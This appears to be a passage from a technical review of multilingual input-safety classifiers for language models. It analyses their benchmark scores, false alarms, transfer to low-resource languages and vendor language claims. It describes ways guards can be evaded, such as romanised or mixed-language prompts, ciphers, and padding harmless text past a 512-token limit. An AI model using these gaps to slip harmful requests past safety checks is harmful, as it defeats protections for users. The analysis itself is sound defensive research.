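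| English | English, German | 83.7 | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | Filipino | 85.7 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Slovenian | Russian, Czech, Finnish | 82.2 | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| Galician | Spanish | 82.9 | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| Marathi | Hindi, Tamil | 83.4 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Georgian | Arabic | 80.8 | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| Thai | Chinese, Vietnamese | 77.7 | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | Hindi, Tamil | 82.0 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | English, German | 82.7 | 84.0 | 75.0 |
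| Hausa | Swahili | 79.1 | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | Arabic | 81.0 | 83.6 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | English, German | 78.5 | 82.6 | 74.4 |

Transfer works very well when judged by the averages. CREST-Large loses less than four points in every held-out language. It does better in Hausa than in Icelandic, a difference Bansal and Mishra attribute to Icelandic's complex word forms.

But four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard cannot raise a false alarm on them, and a program that flagged every prompt would score 100. On JBB-Behaviors, this program would score 66.7. If half the prompts in the sixth set, the Aegis test, are harmful, the program would average about 89 across all six sets, which is higher than any score in the table. CREST-Large beats the program on JBB-Behaviors by only two points in Thai and five in Hausa. The public CREST-Base model scores 62.4 in Thai and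 66.4 in Hausa, slightly worse than the program.

When a set has only harmful prompts, precision is 1 and recall follows directly from F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

CREST-Base's score of 70.9 on HarmBench in Thai therefore means that it caught 55% of the prompts, fewer than the F1 score suggests.

### What Hindi training does for Sindhi

Bansal and Mishra also trained separate models on one language each and tested them on 15 Indian languages. The Hindi model averaged 85.6, the Kannada model 84.8 and the Sindhi model 78.0. On Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1 and the Sindhi model 85.6. On Assamese, the Hindi model scored 83.9 and the Assamese model 84.7. Training on machine-translated data in a low-resource language therefore gave almost no advantage over training on Hindi. The Sindhi training examples were translations too, so native Sindhi data might still help.

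The clusters may matter less than the method implies. On East and Southeast Asian languages, a model trained on Chinese averaged 85.8 and one trained on Hindi averaged 85.1. Bansal and Mishra did not test the clustering directly by comparing their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random.

Training on Hindi and Chinese together raised the average in both groups of languages. All of the gain came from the four sets that contain only harmful prompts. On the two sets that include harmless prompts, the combined model did slightly worse than the model trained on the group's own language, as one would expect if it had simply become more likely to flag any prompt.

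### Where CREST does badly

XSTest, which is in English, tests for false alarms more directly because it includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. CREST-Large scored 69.8 and CREST-Base 67.0. Since 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, a classifier that flagged every prompt would score about 62.

CREST also did poorly on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about local norms that was not translated from English benchmarks. CREST-Large scored 56.8, meaning it caught about 40% of them. CREST-Base caught 53%, and PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter model caught 61%. On the English version of IndicSafe, a South Asian safety set, CREST-Large scored 84.9 and PolyGuard scored 91.4.

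Machine translation produced all of the low-resource test sets in the table. The same systems also produced the training data, so the guard may have learned patterns specific to their output. Prompts written by Hausa speakers would be a harder test.

"Supports 100 languages" means that XLM-R was trained on text in those languages. Bansal and Mishra report separate scores for only 11 low-resource ones. The published clusters include isiXhosa and Scots Gaelic, but neither has a separate score. IsiZulu, Hmong and Guarani are not in any of the clusters.

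### Code-switched prompts

CREST does best against its competitors on CSRT, a set of harmful prompts that each mix several languages. Kumar and colleagues also used CSRT, with labels from GPT-4o, and compared the mixed prompts with English ones. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard | Parameters | Mixed (Bansal and Mishra) | English (Kumar and colleagues) | Mixed (Kumar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
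| CREST-Base | 0.28 billion | 93.2 | not tested | not tested |
| CREST-Large | 0.56 billion | 92.5 | not tested | not tested |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 90.6 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| PolyGuard, smallest | 0.5 billion | 85.4 | 94.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 76.9 | 79.7 | 79.8 |

Most guards perform worse when languages mix. In the same test, the score of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 82.8 to 74.2, while Google's barely changed (83.1 to 82.2). MD Judge, an open guard trained mostly on English, fell from 91.2 to 50.0.

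Bansal and Mishra counted every CSRT prompt as harmful, so their scores of 87% for CREST-Base and 83% for PolyGuard measure only recall. A guard that flagged any prompt that mixed languages would have scored 100%. A mixed-language version of an earlier Aegis dataset is more informative because it also includes harmless prompts. PolyGuard scored 85.1 on it, compared with 87.9 on the English originals and 83.0 on full translations. Familiar English words probably made the mixed prompts easier to classify than the full translations.

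Mixing two languages in a prompt also weakens classifiers less than switching script does. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,049 Bengali prompts in three forms: in Bengali script, in a mixed version with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones, and in Latin letters. PolyGuard passed 33% of the unsafe prompts in Bengali script, 35% of the mixed ones and 60% of the romanised ones. The unsafe prompts include plain insults, which some guards may not aim to catch, but this cannot explain the increase because all three forms contain the same requests.

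### Broad guards

On its own test set in 17 languages, PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.1 for detecting harmful prompts, against 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. GPT-4o translated the test set by criticising and revising its own drafts, a more careful process than the one used for the training data. But both sets came from the same English collection, which gives PolyGuard an advantage.

Adding real conversations to PolyGuard's translated training data had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose by 0.3 points on one group of outside tests and 1.5 on another, and fell by about a point on PolyGuard's own test.

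Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier from the developers of the Qwen models, with claimed support for 119 languages. It sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe, so an operator can change which prompts count as unsafe without retraining the classifier. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the report gives separate scores for the largest languages and a single average for 30 others. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists the 4-billion-parameter version's strict-mode scores as 92.1 in English and 83.9 for those 30 languages combined. The classifier could fail in several of the 30 without the average showing it, and about 80 of the supported languages are not in this test.

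HaloGuard's 4-billion-parameter model, released in July 2026, scored 88.0 on PolyGuard's test set, slightly higher than PolyGuard itself. Such an average can hide differences between types of error, so the next table breaks the result down by error type.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages | 12.7% | 1.3% |
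| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 60.7% | 9.3% |

HaloGuard was trained on Hindi and Thai, among other languages, but it flags more than half of the harmless prompts in each of the two. Its developers attribute this to having little training data on the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. The training data also includes seven African languages, among them isiZulu, Hausa and Yoruba, but PolyGuard's test set has none of the seven.

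To improve the translations, CultureGuard (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) adapts each English example to the target culture before translating it. A prompt about a US social security number could, for instance, become one about a local identity document. Because a model does the adapting, the resulting prompts are still no substitute for ones written by members of that culture.

### Regional guards

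A regional guard focuses only on a few related languages or one country. LionGuard 2 (2025), built for Singapore, covers English, Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil. It uses a small classifier on existing text embeddings, so most of the training effort goes into local examples.

*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard trained with free computing resources on English and ten South Asian languages, with about 25,000 examples in each. Its F1 score for prompts across all 11 languages was 88.1, compared with 81.9 for CultureGuard. It led by 5.6 points in Hindi and 8.5 in Malayalam. The test set came from IndicGuard's own collection, which gave it an advantage.

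Its data is less local than the name implies, because Google's software translated the general and jailbreak examples from English and the culturally adapted ones from Hindi. In one published example, the dataset labels a Marathi request for help with an essay supporting the British Raj as unsafe, under "identity hate", though many history teachers would disagree with that label.

IndicGuard's test on six languages that it was not trained on is the more useful part of the paper for low-resource languages.

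| Held-out language | F1 for prompts | Points below the average of the ten trained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 83.9 | 4.1 |
| Assamese | 82.9 | 5.1 |
| Maithili | 80.6 | 7.4 |
| Sanskrit | 79.1 | 8.8 |
| Dogri | 76.9 | 11.1 |
| Konkani | 75.3 | 12.7 |

The guard transfers to the six languages, but unevenly. The paper puts the loss at roughly 4–8%, which is too low for Dogri and Konkani. However, an appendix gives scores of only 83 to 85 in the ten languages for what looks like the same model, so the losses could be smaller than the table shows. The conditions favoured transfer, since all six languages have relatives in the training data and use scripts that appear there.

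In the same appendix, a single model trained on all 11 languages did about as well in each language as a model trained on that language alone, with differences of at most 1.5 points. Training one model on several related languages seems to reduce its performance in each very little.

Bramhecha and colleagues wrongly report no false alarms on XSTest. The guard flagged 263 of the 450 prompts, but only 200 are unsafe, so it flagged at least 63 of the 250 harmless prompts, or a quarter. The paper's figures are consistent only if just one of the 450 prompts was counted as safe.

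Kabir and colleagues built BanglaShield, a guard for Bengali alone with 237 million parameters. They trained it on about 7,200 prompts, each in the three written forms, and it let through at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form. Part of this success comes from the test set, which shares its sources with the training data. Most of its harmless prompts are also templated customer complaints, which are easy to recognise. The team's comparison of models trained on different forms is more informative. The next table shows each model's F1 score, averaged over four levels of severity.

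| Training data | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on mixed words | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Latin letters only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

A guard can therefore transfer from Hindi to Sindhi and still fail on a language it was trained on when that language is written in another alphabet. Adding more languages to the training data does not solve this problem. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which describes another Bengali guard, notes that PolyGuard and CultureGuard do not directly study romanised or mixed Bengali. HaloGuard's translation instructions even forbade romanised Hindi.

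An operator with users in many countries could run several regional guards and choose among them by language, but that choice would depend on language identification, which is weakest on short, mixed-language and romanised text. Running every guard on every prompt avoids this problem, but their false alarms add up. Most low-resource languages have no regional guard.

### Size and speed

Larger guard models help most in languages other than English. On MultiJail, PolyGuard's smallest model matches the 7-billion-parameter one in English (94.4 and 93.9) but falls behind in the other languages (73.6 and 86.4). On toxic prompts, Qwen3Guard's 0.6-billion version is within two points of the 4-billion one in English but about ten points behind on the 30 pooled languages. The 8-billion version brings no further gain. An operator who chose a guard by its English scores would pick the small one and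 miss its weaker performance in other languages.

Making a classifier larger does not fill gaps in its training data, however. HaloGuard's smaller model flags 68.5% of harmless Hindi prompts, and its larger model, with five times as many parameters, still flags 60.7%.

Small encoders such as CREST are attractive because they label a prompt in one pass, without generating text. Bansal and Mishra say that CREST runs more than ten times faster than large guards, but they publish no timings. By contrast, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained MrGuard to reason about a prompt before labelling it, and X-Guard's classifier also writes an assessment first. A written reason lets a human reviewer see why the guard flagged something, but the user has to wait while the guard writes it. HaloGuard's developers suggest a compromise in which the small model reads everything and passes uncertain cases to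 the larger one.

Small encoders also accept shorter inputs. CREST's limit is 512 tokens, and the same message takes up more tokens in languages that its vocabulary covers badly. If the guard ignores everything past the limit, an attacker can fill that space with harmless text and put the harmful request after it. HaloGuard's developers split long prompts into overlapping windows and flag the whole prompt if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that overlap by half, a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs four passes, while CREST would need 39 with the same proportion of overlap. If CREST wrongly flagged 1% of harmless windows, and the errors were independent, it would flag 32% of harmless prompts of that length. Overlapping windows share text, so the true figure would be lower, though still far above 1%.

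## Detectors that compare meaning across languages

A model that captures meaning well should represent a harmful English request and its isiZulu translation with similar lists of numbers. A detector built from English examples could then recognise the isiZulu version without a translator or any labelled isiZulu prompts. CREST, which is trained on 13 languages to cover 100, relies on this premise. The detectors below get these numbers from a general embedding model, the target model itself, or an encoder trained for the purpose.

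### Comparing prompts with known attacks

Alanova and colleagues built a detector that needs no training, only a list of known attacks. They took 15,237 unsafe English prompts from a public dataset of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. They removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models also classified it as unsafe. The remaining 13,811 prompts form the list, or codebook. BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, turns each prompt into a vector of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1.

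When a prompt x arrives, BGE-M3 computes its embedding f(x), and the detector compares it with every codebook entry c:

s(x) = the largest value of f(x) · c over all entries c

If the vectors f(x) and c have length 1, f(x) · c is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector flags the prompt if s(x) reaches the threshold.

In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers, the threshold is 0.9, and the codebook contains two attacks, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8).

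| Prompt | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation of attack B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 | flagged |
| Harmful request unlike A or B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | passed |
| Harmless question about attack A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | flagged |
| Request for a recipe | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 | passed |

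The detector catches the translated attack, but it misses a new kind of harmful request and flags a harmless question for having the same subject as a known attack.

Alanova and colleagues tested the detector on four English datasets, which they translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with Google Translate and with M2M100, a small open translation model. The codebook came from a separate part of the first dataset. The second consists mostly of stereotyped attacks. JBB-Behaviors and Aegis 2.0 contain more varied harmful requests. The recall figures are for a false-positive rate of about 1% or less.

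| Dataset | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Recall, English | Recall, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.83 | 0.77–0.81 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.72 | 0.66–0.70 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.60–0.63 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation weakens the detector only slightly. It still catches about four in five of the stereotyped attacks after translation, but it catches almost nothing on Aegis, even in English. Its main weakness is therefore unfamiliar requests in any language.

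The paper's main results give lower AUCs of 0.85–0.88 for the translated stereotyped attacks. These seem to have been calculated at a single threshold rather than across all thresholds. At a single threshold, the AUC reduces to (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2. With a threshold of 0.70, the detector caught 70.9% of the attacks that M2M100 had translated into Russian and flagged 0.1% of the harmless prompts. The formula then gives (0.709 + 0.999) / 2 = 0.854, which matches the published figure. The higher values in the table above are therefore more likely to be the true AUCs.

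The choice of embedding model matters most at strict thresholds. On Chinese prompts from the first dataset, translated by M2M100, BGE-M3 had an AUC of 0.78 and multilingual-e5-large had 0.73. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of the harmful prompts and multilingual-e5-large caught only 4.8%.

A larger codebook raises both recall and false alarms, because adding entries can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it. With a quarter of the codebook, the detector caught 52% of the harmful Arabic prompts translated by M2M100 and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. With the full codebook, it caught 70% and flagged 29%.

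Scores also shift between languages, as they do along the harmfulness direction inside small open models. The threshold that flags about 1% of harmless prompts in the first dataset is 0.79 in English but 0.73 or 0.74 in Arabic. Alanova and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.66 for all languages to keep the false-positive rate near 1%. On this dataset, thresholds close to 0.66 flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in several translated versions.

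None of the four languages is low-resource. The results show that the comparison still works after translation into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which all have plenty of text for training an embedding model. The results are only weak evidence of how well it would work in isiZulu or Hmong.

### The threshold behind the 96% reduction

Alanova and colleagues also put the detector in front of three target models and counted successful attacks, which fell by 96.2% on average on the first dataset. The detector is very unlikely to have achieved this at a false-positive rate of about 1%, because at that rate it catches only about 22% of the translated attacks in that dataset.

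The paper does not state which threshold it used for this test, but the number of prompts that passed the detector can be calculated from its figures. Without the detector, 214 of 500 attacks in Russian succeeded against the small model Qwen3-4B. With it, five succeeded. These were 62.5% of the prompts that passed, so eight passed and the detector flagged the other 492. The same calculation for the other translated versions gives 4 to 14 passed prompts each, or a recall of 97–99%.

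Such high recall probably came with very many false alarms. At a looser setting reported elsewhere in the paper, the detector caught 70–91% of the translated attacks and flagged 29–55% of the harmless prompts. Raising recall to 97–99% would require a lower threshold, which would flag even more harmless prompts. Alternatively, the 500 attacks may have overlapped with the codebook, which would make them easy to catch at any threshold. In either case, the 96.2% is not evidence of how the detector would perform in a live service.

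The other three datasets allow the same calculation. The next table compares the reductions with the share of translated prompts flagged, using the paper's false-positive rates at matching levels of recall.

| Dataset | Average fall in successful attacks | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 96.2% | 97–99% | probably at least 29–55% |
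| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 50.0% | about 69–77% | under 1% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 43.7% | 48–70% | 32–46% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 18.6% | 20–27% | 7–10% |

Only the 50% reduction on stereotyped attacks came at a false-positive rate that an operator might accept. Even there, the detector flagged around 70% of the translated attacks but only half of those that would have succeeded. The attacks it missed succeeded more often than average. Against Qwen3-4B, 31% of the Russian attacks that passed the detector succeeded, compared with 18.8% of all Russian attacks. Many of the attacks it flagged were probably familiar ones that the model would have refused anyway.

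### Reading the target model's activations

A separate embedding model may handle a language less well than the target model does. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mismatch by applying a small classifier to the target model's own activations at one layer. The target model computes these activations anyway when it processes the prompt, and the classifier runs before the model writes its answer.

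To choose the layer, they looked for the one where translations are most alike. They fed English sentences e_1 to e_N and their translations l_1 to l_N into Llama 3.3 70B, and averaged the activations at each layer over all the tokens in a sentence. They then calculated a Universality Score, or U-Score:

U-Score = average of cos(e_i, l_i) − average of cos(e_i, l_j) for i ≠ j

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the averaged activations. The first term compares each sentence with its own translation, and the second compares it with translations of other sentences. Without the second term, a layer that represented all sentences almost identically would get a high score. For example, a layer where true translations have an average similarity of 0.95 and unrelated sentences have 0.90 gets a U-Score of only 0.05. Another layer with averages of 0.70 and 0.20 scores 0.50 and is far more useful,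 although its translations are less similar.

The U-Score was highest in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 57 of 81. On four datasets that mix toxic and harmless text, a classifier at layer 57 was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer.

Verma and colleagues took 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, from an earlier version of the Aegis dataset. They translated these into 52 other natural languages with Google's software and into 20 ciphers, which are rule-based encodings of English, such as replacing each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They trained the classifier on the prompts in 29 of the natural languages and eight of the ciphers. The training languages included some with little available text, such as Swahili and Javanese, while isiZulu, Amharic, Lao and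 Sinhala were among those held out.

OmniGuard's average accuracy was 86% across the 53 natural languages and 73% across the 20 ciphers. The next table compares it with other guards.

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard, strict version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
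| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |

OmniGuard's accuracy is less than three points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while PolyGuard's is 15 points lower. But most of the datasets behind these averages, like most of CREST's, contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is just recall, and false positives don't count. This may explain why AegisGuard, an English guard from Nvidia, beats OmniGuard on the ciphers, since it may flag any text it cannot interpret.

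A classifier from the HarmBench project made the opposite mistake and flagged almost nothing. It scored 0.03% on HarmBench's translated prompts, which are all harmful, and 50% on a dataset split evenly between toxic and harmless text.

OmniGuard's accuracy was between 87% and 90% on the five translated datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but 75% and 77% on the two that also contain harmless text. If half of the texts in the mixed datasets are harmless, and OmniGuard catches 88% of the harmful ones there too, an accuracy of 75% means that it flags about 38% of the harmless ones. The true rate could be lower, because the mixed datasets contain toxic comments, which may be harder to catch than requests for dangerous help.

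Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard on the same 37 languages and ciphers as OmniGuard, then tested both guards on languages and ciphers held out from training. OmniGuard scored higher on average (81.9% to 75.1%), but all of its lead came from datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where a guard can't raise a false alarm. On the two datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, PolyGuard scored about a point higher (74.1% to 72.8%, and 72.3% to 71.4%).

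The classifier adapts quickly to new attacks. Verma and colleagues trained a version only on English and tested it on harmful requests hidden in Python code. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples. Aziz and colleagues also improved detection in a new language with a handful of examples. The code test was fairly easy, however. Its harmful items were AdvBench instructions and its harmless ones were internet comments, so the classifier could have learned to tell instructions from comments.

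OmniGuard adds very little computation because it reuses internal representations that the target model already computes when processing the prompt. Classifying the AdvBench prompts took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the next-fastest guard and 410 seconds for PolyGuard.

OmniGuard should improve along with the target model. If a new version of the model learns Hmong, its activations should carry more of the meaning of a Hmong prompt. Verma and colleagues found some support for this, since OmniGuard was generally more accurate in languages where Llama was better at classifying sentences as positive or negative. If the model barely understands a language, the detector may miss harmful prompts in it, though the model is also less likely to give them a useful answer.

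The classifier only works with the model and layer it was trained on, so each new version of the model needs a new classifier. The operator also needs access to the activations, and a customer who rents a commercial model doesn't have it. That customer could run an open model just to screen the prompts, but would have to pay for a second model, which might work less well in some languages than the rented one.

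### Training an encoder to ignore language

A developer can train an encoder to bring translations close together instead of looking for a layer where they already are. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* with a small detector called MLJailDe. It covers English and ten languages they class as low-resource: Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Javanese, Malayalam, Marathi, Swahili, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu.

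The researchers started with 300 jailbreak prompts and 300 harmless ones in English, and set 60 aside for testing. A language model translated each of the other 540 into every language three times and then back into English. The researchers discarded translations whose English version had drifted from the original. They kept a translated jailbreak only if it still drew a harmful answer, and a translated harmless prompt only if it still got an equivalent answer. This produced 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts, including the English originals.

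The encoder turns each prompt i into a list of 128 numbers, z_i, with length 1. Training processes the prompts in batches of 64 and reduces a contrastive loss, which for prompt i is

loss(i) = − average over p of log [ exp(z_i · z_p / T) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / T) ]

Here p runs over the other prompts in the batch with the same label as i, whatever their language, and a runs over all the other prompts in the batch. T is a constant, set to 0.1, that amplifies small differences in similarity. The loss is low when a prompt is much closer to prompts with its own label than to the rest.

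Suppose a batch contains a Bengali jailbreak, an English jailbreak and a harmless Bengali prompt. At first the Bengali jailbreak has a similarity of 0.5 to the English jailbreak and 0.7 to the harmless Bengali prompt, because the encoder groups texts by language. The fraction in the formula is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁷), or 0.12, and the loss is 2.1. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.999 and the loss falls to about 0.001.

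The full objective combines this loss with an ordinary classification loss:

total loss = 0.55 × contrastive loss + 0.45 × classification loss

The classification loss weights mistakes on jailbreaks 1.8 times as heavily as mistakes on harmless prompts, because the data contain 1.8 times as many harmless prompts as jailbreaks.

The contrastive loss pulls all jailbreaks together, including those that ask for different things, so the detector learns to recognise jailbreaks as a type of text more than to match meanings. Jiang and colleagues also tried pulling together only translations of the same prompt, which is closer to comparing meaning. This version caught every jailbreak but flagged far more harmless prompts.

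For the test, Google's software translated the 60 reserved prompts into the ten languages, and people checked the translations. The table combines the results for all 11 languages.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe, best run | 99.7% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| MLJailDe, average of five runs | 98.0% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Same type of encoder, same translated data, ordinary training | 96.7% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
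| GPT-5, asked whether the prompt is safe | 91.6% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| MLJailDe, trained on English only | 97.2% | 10.6% | 19.1% |

Nearly all of this success comes from the translated training data. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data had an F1 score of 96.8%, which is within the range of MLJailDe's five runs (96.6% to 98.5%). The contrastive loss may still help a little, but the test is too small to show it.

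The detector trained only on English tests the premise most directly, and it failed. It caught 35 of the 330 jailbreaks, a recall of 10.6%. If it caught all 30 of the English ones, it caught only five of the 300 in other languages. Its encoder, DeBERTa, had learned mostly from English text, so there was little reason to expect it to place a Tamil jailbreak near an English one. Training on translations made up for this. Switching to a multilingual version of DeBERTa, with the same translations, raised F1 to 99.5%, but Jiang and colleagues did not report how that version did with English training alone.

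The detector worked well on a new language once its training data covered several others. When Jiang and colleagues left out one language at a time and tested on it, F1 averaged 97.1%. It was lowest in Burmese, at 87.7%, where the detector missed five of the 30 jailbreaks. With six languages left out at once, F1 stayed above 95%. Seven of the ten languages are spoken mainly in South Asia and several are closely related, so most of the languages left out had a relative in the training data.

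These scores probably overstate how well the detector would do in practice. Each language has only 30 jailbreaks, so one missed prompt changes its recall by 3.3 points. The researchers also tracked performance on the test prompts during training. F1 peaked at 98.5% after 11 passes through the data and was 91.1% after 13, so the headline figure appears to depend on stopping training at a favourable point.

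The detector may also depend on how jailbreaks begin. Like CREST, it reads at most 512 tokens, while the prompts in the speed test averaged 1,526. If both counts use the same kind of token, it reads only about the first third of an average prompt. This can be enough to recognise a long role-play jailbreak by its opening, but not a harmful request further down. Detecting a short harmful request with no jailbreak text around it, like those that worked on GPT-4 in 2023, is a different task that this test did not cover.

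### Languages the encoder barely knows

All these detectors fail if the encoder has learned too little of a language to represent its meaning. *Mobilizing the Archive* (Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this for 20 languages with very little text. An embedding model was given a set of sentences and their translations, mostly into English, and had to pick the closest translation for each sentence. The table shows how often three embedding models picked the wrong translation in eight of the languages.

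| Language | Does SONAR support it? | LASER2 | LaBSE | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguayan Guarani | yes | 71.7% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| Wolof | yes | 76.4% | 26.2% | 0.7% |
| Southwestern Dinka | yes | 79.5% | 38.0% | 9.6% |
| Dogri | no | 40.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Chuvash | no | 76.2% | 33.7% | 33.4% |
| Mambae | no | 46.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| Lezghian | no | 87.4% | 51.7% | 77.0% |
| Arapaho | no | 96.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

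An embedding model can work well in a language with little text if it was trained on that language. SONAR almost never fails in Guarani, one of the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues used to attack GPT-4, while LASER2 fails on most sentences. SONAR usually makes many errors in languages it does not support. Dogri is the exception, probably because it is close to Hindi and uses the same script.

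The error rates are only a rough guide to how a detector would perform. The model had 50 candidate sentences to choose from in Mambae but 4,892 in Arapaho, which makes the Arapaho task much harder. Finding an exact translation is also harder than recognising a general type of attack, so an error rate of 30% does not rule out a useful detector. With an error rate of 95%, as in Arapaho, an English codebook would probably be useless. SONAR did well in Guarani and Wolof, but none of the detectors above uses it, so it has yet to be tested on harmful prompts in those languages.

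Removing traces of language from finished embeddings does not seem to fix poor performance in low-resource languages. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied two encoders that match images with text. Both scored more than 30 points lower in low-resource languages such as Swahili than in languages such as English. The researchers altered the embeddings until a simple classifier could hardly tell which language a text was in, but matching in the low-resource languages changed by at most 1.5 points. Retraining the early layers to bring texts with the same content together improved matching by 9.6 points in one encoder and 17.1 in the other. If text detectors behave similarly, a developer would have to train the encoder on each group of languages it serves badly.

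That training needs sentences paired with their translations, and most languages have few of these online. According to Meng and colleagues, collecting such pairs from the web works reliably for only about 200 languages, while one archive of grammars and dictionaries covers more than 4,000. They extracted an average of 2,578 pairs per language from scanned books in that archive. They used the pairs to improve translation, but a developer could also train an encoder on them.

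## Which languages the checks have been shown to cover

Published test results for input checks cover far fewer languages than vendors' support lists. Amazon lists 84 languages and script variants for its filter against harmful prompts, and Microsoft advertises support for more than 100 languages. An outside comparison of both services covers only four. For languages such as isiZulu, Hausa and Yoruba, the best evidence comes from tests of open guard models. Most of these models make many more errors in those languages than in English.

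### Pre-training, support and testing

Published test results for a language are much better evidence that a guard model covers it than pre-training data or a vendor's list of supported languages, especially if the test includes harmless prompts. CREST's claim to cover 100 languages rests on pre-training, which happens before a model is trained to recognise harm. Pre-training on text in a language shows only that the model can process some of that language. A vendor's list indicates that the product should work in a language, but not how well.

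Microsoft makes three different claims about the languages covered by Azure AI Content Safety, its cloud filter. In the catalogue entry *Azure AI Content Safety*, it claims support for more than 100 languages. In a blog post, it says it trained the model on more than 100 languages but designed it to support eight. In answers to customers' questions, it names the same eight as the languages in which it specifically trained and tested the models. Amharic, for example, is on Microsoft's *Language support* list but is not one of the eight.

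### The vendors' lists

The table lists the languages that vendors name for their filters against harmful prompts. The Llama Guard 3 entry comes from Meta's 2024 documentation, as cited by Upadhayay and Behzadan.

| Service | Languages named | Vendor's claim | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | trained and tested | undated |
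| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | 84 entries, including Bengali, Javanese, Sinhala and Swahili | tested in all, tuned for 17 | undated |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish | tuned and tested | undated |
| Google Model Armor | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | tested | 8 June 2025 |
| Llama Guard 3 | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | supported | 2024 |

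Amazon has quickly expanded the list of languages that Bedrock Guardrails supports. AWS, its cloud business, added French and Spanish in 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*). Six months later, it introduced the Standard tier with up to 60 languages (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). The current list (*Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*) separates languages for which Amazon tuned its models from those in which it only tested them. The list gives no scores, so customers can't tell how well the filter did in a language that Amazon tested.

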